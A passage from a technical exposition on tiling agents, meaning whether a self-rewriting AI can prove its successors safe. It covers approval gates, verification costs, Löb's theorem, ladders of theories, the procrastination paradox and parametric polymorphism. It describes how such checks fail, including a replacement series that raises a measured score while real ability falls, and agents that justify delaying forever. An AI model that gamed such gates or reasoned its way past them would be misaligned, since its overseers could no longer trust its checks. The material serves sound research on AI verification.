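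Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs the program that defeats a given gate. They extend the result to a *searcher*, which has an apparently easier task. It receives a list of proposals, together with the code that generates the list, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. No searcher can always do this, because the generator can include one candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. Making the gate's choices random doesn't help, since a deterministic program can calculate how likely the gate is to approve each candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate that defeats it harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

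The result does not rule out a cautious parent. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is a gate that approves a replacement only when a sound theory proves it is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that the second kind of gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that q beats p, one must prove that p scores 0, and p may score 0 because it runs forever. No fixed sound theory proves this for every program that runs forever. The parent accepts that loss when it refuses programs it cannot understand. It loses nothing by refusing the contrary program q, because it can write 2 and 6 with a simpler program. But Moser and colleagues assume that the gate's theory is sound, and a parent that wants to approve a copy of itself must prove this, which takes it back to line 6.

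Checking becomes both sound and complete when every part of the search has a limit that the gate can compute beforehand. Moser and colleagues limit the number of candidates, the steps for generating each one, and the steps for running it. The gate checks whether the program outputs 1 within the allowed steps, rather than whether it ever does. With these limits, it can try every candidate. For 100 candidates, with limits of a million steps for generating each one and a million for each run, the simulations take at most 201 million steps, including one run of p. The contrary program no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself to do the opposite of what the searcher predicts, and it would exceed its own limit before finishing.

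This guarantee depends on simulation, so it requires the computation that the Vingean principle is meant to avoid. Moser and colleagues extend the method to agents that interact with an environment. They assume finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, limited computation per round, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate then examines every sequence of observations, which again means up to 2⁴⁰ cases for a 20-bit sensor and two rounds.

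The limited score can also mislead, as Moser and colleagues show by constructing a series of programs. With ten tasks and a time limit, for example, the first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Each replacement solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another at all. After five replacements, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program eventually solves has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate assessed the measured score correctly every time, and no deception was involved. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have exposed the loss.

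### What verification costs in practice

A logically possible proof may still take years to write. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported using formal proof as the main way of validating the Core i7 processor's execution cluster, the part that carries out the processor's elementary instructions. They dropped the usual testing meant to exercise as much of the design as possible. The verification took about twenty person-years.

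Proving software correct can take many person-years of work. seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the program that controls the hardware for all other programs. Its main correctness proof dates from 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C code. The group estimates the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design and programming, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) attributes about 20 of those to the verification project.

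AI agents have since greatly reduced the human labour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report a machine-checked proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the work took 102 days, including developing the method from a bare idea. If both authors worked on nothing else, that comes to about seven months of labour. They also found 11 bugs in the kernel.

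The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 27 for seL4. It is longer partly because it covers more, going down to the individual steps of the processor and including several processor cores running at once, interrupts and power failures. But a parent with a limited proof budget still has to store and check every line, however little computation the suggester used to write it.

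Other figures suggest that quick proofs still depend on earlier human work. Wang and colleagues' expert moved CompCert to Lean in about six weeks, completing 4,908 proof obligations. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, but the port started from its finished definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Rocq. People also gave Kan and colleagues' agent its statements. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan for their proof in detail. Their agents helped write the intermediate specifications, but the researchers were heavily involved in designing them, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The computation can also be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals with one existing agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model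 fees. The estimate is rough because the price per goal comes from benchmark problems, not seL4.

The theorem about xv6 restricts what the system may print on the screen after certain commands, but a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, just as a copy that never acts satisfies "G or D". Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this by running the system in an emulator and checking that it responds. The proof also relies on a mathematical model of the processor, and they found a bug in that model too. A parent that reasons from a faulty description of the copy's machine can prove a false conclusion without making a logical mistake.

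The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes feeding large amounts of automatically generated input to a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test exposed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The proof about zlib did not cover the code containing the error, which was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. In a copy, an error of this kind could let a malformed proof from the suggester overwrite the registers before the checker rejected it.

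## Why a parent can vouch only for a copy with a weaker theory

In the register task, the parent's proof has to get from "the copy's theory proves that writing these numbers leads to G" to "writing these numbers leads to G". When the parent and the copy use the same theory, a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 blocks this step. Let T be a consistent theory at least as strong as PA, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ, an instance of its own soundness schema, only if it can also prove φ.

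If T is consistent, it cannot prove even the conditional "if T proves that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". If it did, then by Löb's theorem it would prove the false statement 3 × 5 = 12, and since it also proves that 3 × 5 is 15, it would be inconsistent.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can use its own text. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, compares the argument to a joke proof about a sentence S that amounts to "if S is true, Santa is real". If S is true, then both the conditional and its "if" part hold, so Santa is real. This proves the conditional, which is S itself, so S is true and Santa is real. This paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. But it can define provability,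 and Löb's proof is the same argument with "provable" in place of "true".

The proof needs three facts about provability:

- *Checking.* If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can reproduce the routine check of the proof.
- *Joining.* T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A needs only one more line to give B.
- *Checking inside T.* T proves □A → □□A. This is the checking fact turned into a theorem of T, and the full derivation takes about a dozen pages.

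Every formula in the second column below is a theorem of T, given the assumption in line 7.

| Line | Formula | In words | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". | Choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | The left-to-right half of line 1 is provable. | Checking |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then φ". | Joining |
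| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | If L is provable, and provably so, then φ is provable. | Joining |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, it is provably so. | Checking inside T |
| 6 | □L → □φ | If L is provable, then φ is provable. | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | If φ is provable, then φ. | **Assumption** |
| 8 | □L → φ | If L is provable, then φ. | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | L holds. | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | L is provable. | Checking |
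| 11 | φ | φ holds. | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, true or false.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The schema's instance for 0 = 1 is the claim that T is consistent, so if T proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. But the parent already reasons in T, and it needs the schema as a step in an argument about another machine, not as evidence that T is reliable.

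### Where the parent's proof breaks

Let φ(m, n) be the statement "if the copy writes m and n, then G". The parent doesn't know which numbers the copy will write, so it needs □φ(m, n) → φ(m, n) for all m and n at once. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) defines the *uniform reflection schema*, which puts "for all numbers" in front of each instance. From here on, the soundness schema will have that form.

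If the copy reasons in T, Löb's theorem applies to every pair of numbers. For 2 and 6, the parent can prove φ(2, 6) by arithmetic. Writing 3 and 5 would not achieve G, so φ(3, 5) is true only if the copy never writes them. The parent can prove □φ(3, 5) → φ(3, 5) only if it can prove φ(3, 5), which means proving that the copy never writes 3 and 5. But the argument from the copy's code was supposed to establish that. A parent that could trace the copy's whole run could prove it directly and wouldn't need the argument.

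The parent's difficulty disappears if the copy uses a sufficiently weaker theory S. The box in the parent's proof then refers to provability in S, so Löb's theorem no longer applies, and T may well prove that whatever S proves is true. Giving the copy a stronger theory doesn't help, because every proof in T is also a proof in the stronger theory, and a parent that could prove the stronger theory's schema could therefore prove T's too.

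A parent reasoning in the obvious way can vouch only for successors with weaker theories, a problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Löbian obstacle*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still cite it as a serious obstacle to tiling for agents that must prove their actions meet a criterion, and they study agents that maximise expected utility instead.

### One proof at a time

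The parent can accept any particular proof. For each number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code such a proof, T can prove φ by following it, and so proves the conditional. If p doesn't, a finite check in T shows this, and the conditional holds because its first part is false. But by Löb's theorem, T does not in general prove the single statement "for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ".

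A parent could use this by making the copy submit each proof for approval before acting. That would be safe by the parent's own standards, but the parent would have to keep running and check proofs as fast as the copy produced them, which would defeat the purpose of building a faster successor. An agent that has rewritten itself cannot rely on this arrangement, because its earlier version no longer exists to check the proofs.

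### The ladder of theories

Since the designers believe that T is sound, they could add its soundness schema as new axioms. The resulting theory, T+1, proves the soundness schema for T but not its own. They could also use self-reference to write a schema about the enlarged theory itself, but by Löb's theorem that theory would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Gödel similarly argued in a 1951 lecture that anyone who recognises that a system of axioms is correct also recognises that it is consistent, and so knows something the axioms do not prove.

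Repeating the addition gives a sequence of theories T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, like the one behind Fallenstein's players AI(0), AI(1) and AI(2). T+ω contains the axioms of all these theories.

| Parent's theory | What it adds to T | Theories on the ladder that its successor may use |
|---|---|---|
| T | Nothing | None |
| T+1 | The schema for T | T |
| T+2 | The schemas for T and T+1 | T or T+1 |
| T+3 | The schemas for T, T+1 and T+2 | T, T+1 or T+2 |
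| T+ω | The schema for T+n, for every finite n | T+n, for any finite n |

Suppose the first agent uses T+3. It can build a successor that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. The last agent cannot vouch for a successor that also uses T. If T is PA, it can still vouch for successors that use fragments of PA with restricted induction, so the theories can keep getting weaker.

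An agent that uses T+ω can give its successor T+1,000,000 or higher, but it has to write a specific T+n into the successor's code, and from then on n can only fall. It cannot give the successor T+ω, because before the successor has produced its proofs, the parent has no single value of n that covers them all. Any one proof in T+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some T+n, and once the parent knows n, it can trust the proof.

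The ladder continues past ω. *Ordinals* extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all of them is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) describes a related ladder in which the theory at each stage adds to the starting theory a soundness principle for every earlier stage. An agent at stage ω+2 can build one at ω+1, which can build one at ω, whose successor must be at a finite stage. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so every chain of successors down the ladder is finite, however high it starts.

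### Endless chains outside the ladder

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that a program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories outside this ladder, each of which proves that the next is consistent. But a parent needs its successor's theory to be sound, and a consistent theory can be unsound.

Albert Visser found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next. Łełyk and Walsh give a version in which theory n contains the schema for its successor only if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Visser's theories are all consistent but not 1-consistent, which means each proves that a particular program halts when that program actually runs forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a closely related device in one of their working repairs.

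An earlier theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh, which Łełyk and Walsh set out to extend, rules out a better version of such a chain. A theory is *2-consistent* if it is right whenever it proves that some number x passes a given mechanical test for every number y. No program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and the soundness schema implies 2-consistency, so no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the schema for the next.

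The theorem covers any chain of agents in which each writes the next one's code without outside input, because running the first agent then generates the whole list. If such a chain is endless and each theory proves the soundness schema for the next, the first theory must prove something false. Otherwise the schema it proves would be true, so the second theory would be sound, and so would every later one.

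Using a stronger soundness principle does not remove the limit. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that endless chains exist when each theory proves only that the next is right about which programs halt. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no endless chain of suitably sound theories exists for a much stronger principle, which concerns statements about all sets of numbers. Their result also covers chains that no program could list.

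### What a weaker theory loses

Moving down one step on the ladder loses theorems about ordinary whole numbers. The standard example comes from Reuben Goodstein, who published it in 1944. First write a number as a sum of powers of a base, and write the exponents in that base too. In base 3, for example, 34 is 3³ + 2 × 3 + 1. Replacing every 3 with 4, including the one in the exponent, gives 4⁴ + 2 × 4 + 1 = 265. A *Goodstein sequence* starts with any number in base 2, changes every 2 to 3 and subtracts 1, then changes every 3 to 4 and subtracts 1, and continues in this way. Starting from 3, it runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

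| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base with ω, as in the last column, which turns each number into an ordinal. Changing the base leaves this ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. So the ordinals keep decreasing, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. The number of steps the sequence from 4 takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

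For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence ends, in principle by writing out the whole calculation. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen 2014) gives an elementary proof of this result. The ordinals assigned to the terms of these sequences all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that PA is consistent if no computation of a certain simple kind produces an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀. Rathjen shows how to slow down any such endless sequence until some Goodstein sequence stays above it forever and so never reaches 0. So if PA could prove that all Goodstein sequences end, it could prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem.

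Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft did not check the claim that PA with its soundness schema proves the general statement, but results in proof theory confirm it. PA can show how to construct, for every starting number m, a proof in PA that the sequence from m ends. PA with the schema therefore proves that the sequence ends for every m.

Only part of the schema is needed to recover Goodstein's theorem, but adding just the axiom "PA is consistent" would not be enough. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, reports that PA proves Goodstein's statement equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. 1-consistency is the part of the schema that covers claims that some program halts, and it is strictly stronger than consistency.

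The Paris–Harrington principle, a statement about colouring sets of n numbers, follows the same pattern. *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016) notes that a fragment of PA can prove the principle when n and the number of colours are fixed, but that this fragment allows more induction as n increases. PA does not prove the principle for all n at once.

An agent could lose a usable plan by handing over to a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose a program writes 1 in both registers, waits for someone to type a starting number of any length, runs the Goodstein sequence from that number, and writes 2 and 6 when the sequence reaches 0. An agent with PA+1 can prove that the registers will eventually hold 2 and 6, whatever the person types. Its successor with PA can prove this once it knows the number, but can't prove it in advance for all numbers.

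No real machine would finish running that program from 4, and most mathematics doesn't need theorems of this kind. Cheng cites Ulrich Kohlenbach's view that the tools of ordinary mathematics very rarely exceed the strength of PA. An agent that started far up the ladder might therefore lose many steps without becoming noticeably worse at engineering. But every lost step matters for self-modification, because the lost theorems include the ones the agent needs to approve its next successor.

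### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show why three ways of getting around the obstacle fail. Safe(x) means "action x leads to G or the default outcome".

The first repair replaces Safe(x) with a test that refers to its own provability. Let ψ(x) be equivalent to "Safe(x), or T proves ψ(x)", and let the copy act once it has a proof of ψ(x). The parent can now complete its argument without the soundness schema. If the copy acts, then T proves ψ(x), so ψ(x) holds by definition. But then T proves □ψ(x) → ψ(x), so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(x) for every action x. The copy would therefore approve writing 3 and 5. Löb's theorem answered a question the logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable.

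Another attempt keeps Safe(x) but uses an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each consists of T and the soundness schema for the next one, so each parent can trust its successor, and no theory explicitly contains its own schema. The trouble is that all the theories have the same form. Adding 1 to every index in a proof in T₀ turns it into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. For any φ that doesn't mention the indices, T₀ can then reason as follows:

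1. If T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ, by adding 1 to every index.
2. If T₁ proves φ, then φ, by the soundness schema for T₁.
3. So if T₀ proves φ, then φ.

The first step makes T₀ inconsistent because it gives T₀ its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves every φ the schema covers, including 0 = 1. Work by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay shows that changing the details does not avoid the problem. As Łełyk and Walsh report, no program can list consistent theories that extend PA if PA proves that each theory in the list proves the consistency of the next.

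The last repair relies on the designers' trust in T. They would accept an action if T proves it safe, or if T proves that T proves it safe, and so on to any depth. The repair therefore lets the copy act when it has proved that, for some k, Safe(x) with k boxes in front of it is true. If the copy had proved this for a particular k, such as 5, the parent could add one more box and conclude that the statement holds with 6. But the copy may have proved only that some k exists. The parent must then infer that some k works from the fact that T proves some k works, which again requires the soundness schema. This inference can fail because a consistent theory can prove that a number with some property exists when no such number does, as happens when one adds the axiom "PA contains a contradiction" to PA.

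The first and third repairs show why rewording the test doesn't help. Let C(x) be any test of an action x. If T proves that C(x) holds whenever T proves C(x), then by Löb's theorem T proves C(x) for every action, and the test excludes nothing. Otherwise, the parent cannot infer that C(x) is true from the copy's proof of it.

### What a repair would have to achieve

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for a satisfactory solution. The first, *unending trust*, is that agents should be able to approve successors forever without their theories falling below some fixed strength. The ladder fails this requirement because it always ends.

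The second is *coherent general belief*. An agent that believes it can prove a statement for each number n should also believe the statement for all n. An agent that uses PA fails to do this for Goodstein sequences. It can prove that PA proves each sequence finite, but it can't prove that all of them are finite. No consistent theory of the kind Löb's theorem covers can fully meet this requirement. Such a theory T proves that, for every number p, it can prove "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If T could always infer a statement for all p from its provability for each p, it would prove its own soundness schema and therefore a contradiction.

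The agent should also have *trust in its own code*. Suppose it plans to wait until tomorrow, read the sensor and then act on whatever proof it finds. To justify waiting, it must conclude today, from its own program, that tomorrow's action will lead to G or the default outcome. It doesn't have tomorrow's proof yet, so this requires the same inference as trusting a copy.

The fourth requirement is *equal trust in an outside machine running the same program*. If the agent can justify relying on tomorrow's version of itself, it should also be able to justify relying on a machine across the room with the same code and sensor reading. A rule that lets the agent trust its own processor without proof would satisfy the third requirement but not this one.

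## Rules that let the chain of copies continue without loss of strength

An endless series of theories, each containing the soundness schema for the next, is inconsistent if all the theories have the same form. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to change the series to make it consistent, so that a chain of copies can use it forever. Herreshoff's method attaches a condition to each schema, while Benja Fallenstein's uses a constant that stands for an unknown number.

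### Herreshoff's descending theories

Let C(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". For each number n, the theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

C(n) → ("Tₙ₊₁ proves φ" → φ).

PA can prove or refute the condition for any specific number. For example, it proves that 7 does not encode a proof of a contradiction. So T₇ proves C(7), and therefore proves the full soundness schema for T₈. An agent that uses T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

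Every theory in the series contains PA and proves the soundness schema for another theory that contains PA, so each one still proves Goodstein's theorem.

The condition also blocks the argument that showed the unconditional series is inconsistent. That argument turned a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁ by adding 1 to every index. Here, adding 1 would also turn C(0) into C(1), and PA cannot prove in general that C(n) implies C(n+1). If it could, it could prove by induction that ZF is consistent, which it cannot do.

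To see that T₀ is consistent, first suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that the smallest number coding a contradiction is 3. Then C(3) is false, so the extra axioms of T₃ have no effect and T₃ amounts to PA. T₂ adds the schema for T₃, which makes it PA+1 on the ladder of theories. T₁ is then PA+2 and T₀ is PA+3, all of them sound. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 3 and can be formalized in ZF, so ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

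Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Then some finite proof shows this, so ZF proves that T₀ is inconsistent. ZF also proves that if ZF were inconsistent, T₀ would be consistent. Together these give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is possible only if ZF is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and the same argument covers every later theory.

The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the series, then C(n) holds for every n, the theories have the same form again, and adding 1 to every index produces the old contradiction. T₀ with this axiom is therefore inconsistent, so T₀ alone proves that the axiom is false.

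An agent using T₀ can therefore prove C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, but it also proves that C(n) fails for some n. At that n the theory would be no stronger than PA, and an agent using it could not vouch for an equally strong successor. So the agent using T₀ believes that its line of successors will end there, although in reality the line can go on forever.

How much harm the false belief does depends on the goal. The agent may wait forever for a program to find a contradiction in ZF before writing 2 and 6, just as an agent with the axiom "PA contains a contradiction" may wait for one in PA. But T₀ cannot prove that an action will never put wrong numbers in the registers if it will. If the wrong numbers appeared at tick 40, T₀ could prove this by calculating the first 40 ticks, which would contradict its own theorem. Because T₀ is consistent, its theorems that something will *never* happen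 are reliable, at least in a world whose course an agent could calculate, but its theorems that something will *eventually* happen may be false.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors can also put a task off forever. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that wants someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or leave it to its successor, which faces the same choice at the next step.

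Suppose that agent n uses Tₙ and acts at tick n. It presses the button unless its checker has accepted a proof that if it delays, the button will be pressed at some time. The agent can produce such a proof as follows:

1. If agent n delays, agent n+1 will either press the button or delay.
2. If agent n+1 presses the button, the goal is achieved.
3. If agent n+1 delays, then by its code it has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that its delay leads to the button being pressed.
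4. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in this case too, the button will be pressed.
5. So if agent n delays, the button will be pressed.

The fourth line uses the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, which Tₙ proves. Every agent in the chain can therefore justify delaying, and if they all delay, nobody ever presses the button, even though no agent has broken its rule or made a mistake in its proof.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a technical note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that states this in general form. If infinitely many theories extend PA and each proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which its axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains "numbers"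 larger than all of these.

The button example shows why the theorem holds. If the axioms of T₀ were true of the ordinary numbers, its theorems would be too, and someone would press the button at some ordinary tick, but nobody does. In a nonstandard model, someone presses it at a tick whose number is larger than every ordinary number. An agent using T₀ likewise expects a press that doesn't happen at any ordinary tick, because it expects the delays to stop at the latest when the tick number codes a contradiction in ZF, and no ordinary number codes one.

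An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button immediately. It can't prove the soundness schema for a successor with the same theory, so it can't justify delay, and it presses by default when it has no proof. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way standard set theory solves the procrastination paradox. The ladder of theories also solves it, because the loss of strength that makes the ladder unsatisfactory limits the number of delays. An agent that starts with PA+7 can leave the button to a successor with PA+6, and the chain can delay seven times in this way. The agent using PA can't justify an eighth delay, so it presses.

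No real machine runs forever, and most real tasks have deadlines, which would remove the paradox. A penalty for delay would also remove it. If the prize shrank by 1% at every tick, delay could never do as well as pressing at once, so the agent couldn't justify it. But these changes only rule out one bad plan, without fixing the reasoning that produced it. The agent accepted a false conclusion because it trusted its successor's reasoning, and it could accept other false conclusions in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the informal argument doesn't depend on formal proofs, and they report that a system based on probabilities is open to it in almost the same form.

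### Safety for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's repair, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes a piece of code that works for many types of data. Call the theory K. It contains PA and a new constant κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for a number that the axioms leave open. For every formula φ(κ), it also has the axiom

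κ > 0 → ("K proves φ(κ)" → φ(κ − 1)).

If K proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1, provided κ is greater than 0. This rule is slightly weaker than the soundness schema, and the difference is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. K cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it cannot prove the schema unconditionally.

An induction shows that K's axioms are true whatever number κ stands for:

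- If κ is 0, the new axioms hold because their "if" part is false, and the rest of K is ordinary arithmetic.
- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is 4. Then everything K proves is true when κ is 4. In particular, if K proves φ(κ), then φ(4) is true. But this is what the new axioms assert when κ is 5, so they are true for 5 as well.

The same step leads from any number to the next. So K is sound for every value of κ, unlike Herreshoff's theories, which all prove something false.

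To use K, an agent needs a different rule of action. It may act only if it has a proof in K that nothing bad will happen during the κ ticks after it acts. In the register world, something bad happens if the registers hold anything other than 2 and 6 or the original zeros. Suppose that agent A acts at tick 0 by building agent B, which will follow the same rule at tick 1. A can argue like this:

1. If κ is 0, the rule demands nothing.
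2. If κ is greater than 0, the registers still hold 0 at tick 1, because building B doesn't change them.
3. By its code, B either does nothing, which is safe, or has a proof in K that its action is safe for κ ticks after tick 1.
4. By the new axiom, B's action is then safe for κ − 1 ticks after tick 1, which means from tick 2 to tick κ.
5. Together with line 2, this covers every tick from 1 to κ, as the rule demands.

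No agent knows what κ is, but an example with κ = 5 shows how the pieces fit. A builds B, B builds C, and C writes the numbers:

| Agent | Acts at tick | Action | Ticks its proof must cover | Ticks it checks itself | Ticks it takes from its successor's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Builds B | 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| B | 1 | Builds C | 2 to 6 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| C | 2 | Writes 2 and 6 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | None |

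B's proof covers five ticks, ending at tick 6, but the axiom lets A use only the first four. A doesn't need tick 6, because its own proof ends at tick 5. Each agent loses the last tick of its successor's proof but adds one at the start, so the length stays the same. C could also have built another agent, and the chain could have continued forever with the same theory and rule.

The designers know that K is sound for every value of κ, so A's proof is correct for any number of ticks, and the registers never hold wrong numbers. A cannot reach this conclusion itself, because its axioms treat κ as one particular number.

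The same limitation weakens the general beliefs of an agent that reasons in K. The agent can prove that every Goodstein sequence ends if κ is greater than 0, but this argument does not let it prove the statement without that condition, although its designers know that every Goodstein sequence ends.

Parametric polymorphism blocks the procrastination paradox. If every agent delayed because it had proved in K that someone would press the button, K would have proved something false, which is impossible because K is sound. The attempted proof fails at κ = 0, where the agent may not trust its successor but would still have to show that the button gets pressed.

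But an agent with this rule also can't pursue a goal that may be achieved at any time. "Someone presses the button eventually" can't fail within any fixed number of ticks, so a proof of safety for κ ticks doesn't show whether the goal will be achieved. The agent can pursue a goal with a deadline, such as "someone presses the button by tick 100", because missing the deadline is a bad event at a definite tick.

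A second limitation concerns agents that exist at the same time. Suppose another machine reports at tick 0 that K proves a plan safe for the next κ ticks. The agent can conclude only that the plan is safe for κ − 1 ticks. If κ were 5, that would cover ticks 1 to 4, but the agent's rule requires ticks 1 to 5, so the agent must ask for the proof and check it line by line. When the other agent acts one tick later, the passage of time makes up for the lost tick, but here no time has passed. The same problem arises when a successor rewrites itself ten times within one tick, unless the designers make the ticks short enough that each rewrite falls in a separate tick.

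The idea can be extended by letting κ be an infinite ordinal instead of a number. LessWrong lists a May 2014 post on this by Squark, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. The axiom needs a new form in this case, because the first infinite ordinal, ω, has no ordinal just before it, so "κ − 1" is undefined there. A natural replacement lets an agent conclude φ(α) for every ordinal α below κ. The induction that shows K is sound still works, because induction also works over the ordinals. But any argument about successor agents that relies on the single value just before κ fails at ω and needs a different proof.

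### Sound theories for goals of avoidance

Fallenstein also found an endless series of sound theories in which each theory proves that statements of a certain form are true if the next theory proves them. Fallenstein and Soares give the form as "for every number ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can check ψ for any given k and ℓ. Their example of such a ψ is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world".

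These are statements that something never happens, so if the successor's theory is consistent, any of them that it proves is true. If one were false, some ℓ would be a counterexample. The theory could verify the counterexample by calculation and would then contradict itself. This is why the series doesn't conflict with the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh, which rules out endless series of sound theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next.

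The restriction is looser than it seems, because it still allows an agent to compare infinite sums of rewards. Take an agent that discounts its rewards as in Everitt and colleagues' model, with γ at 0.9 and a highest possible total of 10. To adopt a plan, it must check that the plan's infinite sum of rewards is at least as large as its fallback's, and no program can do that directly. But the rewards still to come are bounded. After ten ticks, for example, the plan can earn at most about 3.5 more. Fallenstein and Soares therefore restate the comparison as a claim about every pair of cut-off points. What the plan has earned by the first, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, must be at least what the fallback has earned by the second. If the plan's total is actually lower than the fallback's, this condition fails for some pair. When the rewards and weights are fractions that a program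 can calculate, the claim has the form the theories can handle. Fallenstein and Soares state that an agent can then justify successors much as before, though they leave out the details of the proof.

They also point out a difficulty when the fallback is to carry on unchanged, as it is for a Gödel machine. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine needs an upper limit on what it would earn by carrying on. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, the checker might accept a "proof" for any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on would be optimal. A proof that the later self's theory is consistent would exclude this lucky case, but the machine would still have to show that its later self won't find an equally good action by a genuine proof.

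### A separate test for rewriting

An agent can also keep one theory forever by using different tests for outside actions and rewrites. Before an outside action, it must prove, as usual, that the action leads to G or the default outcome. Before a rewrite, it needs to prove only that the new program will follow the same two tests, acting on the world or rewriting itself only after checking the proof that the relevant test requires.

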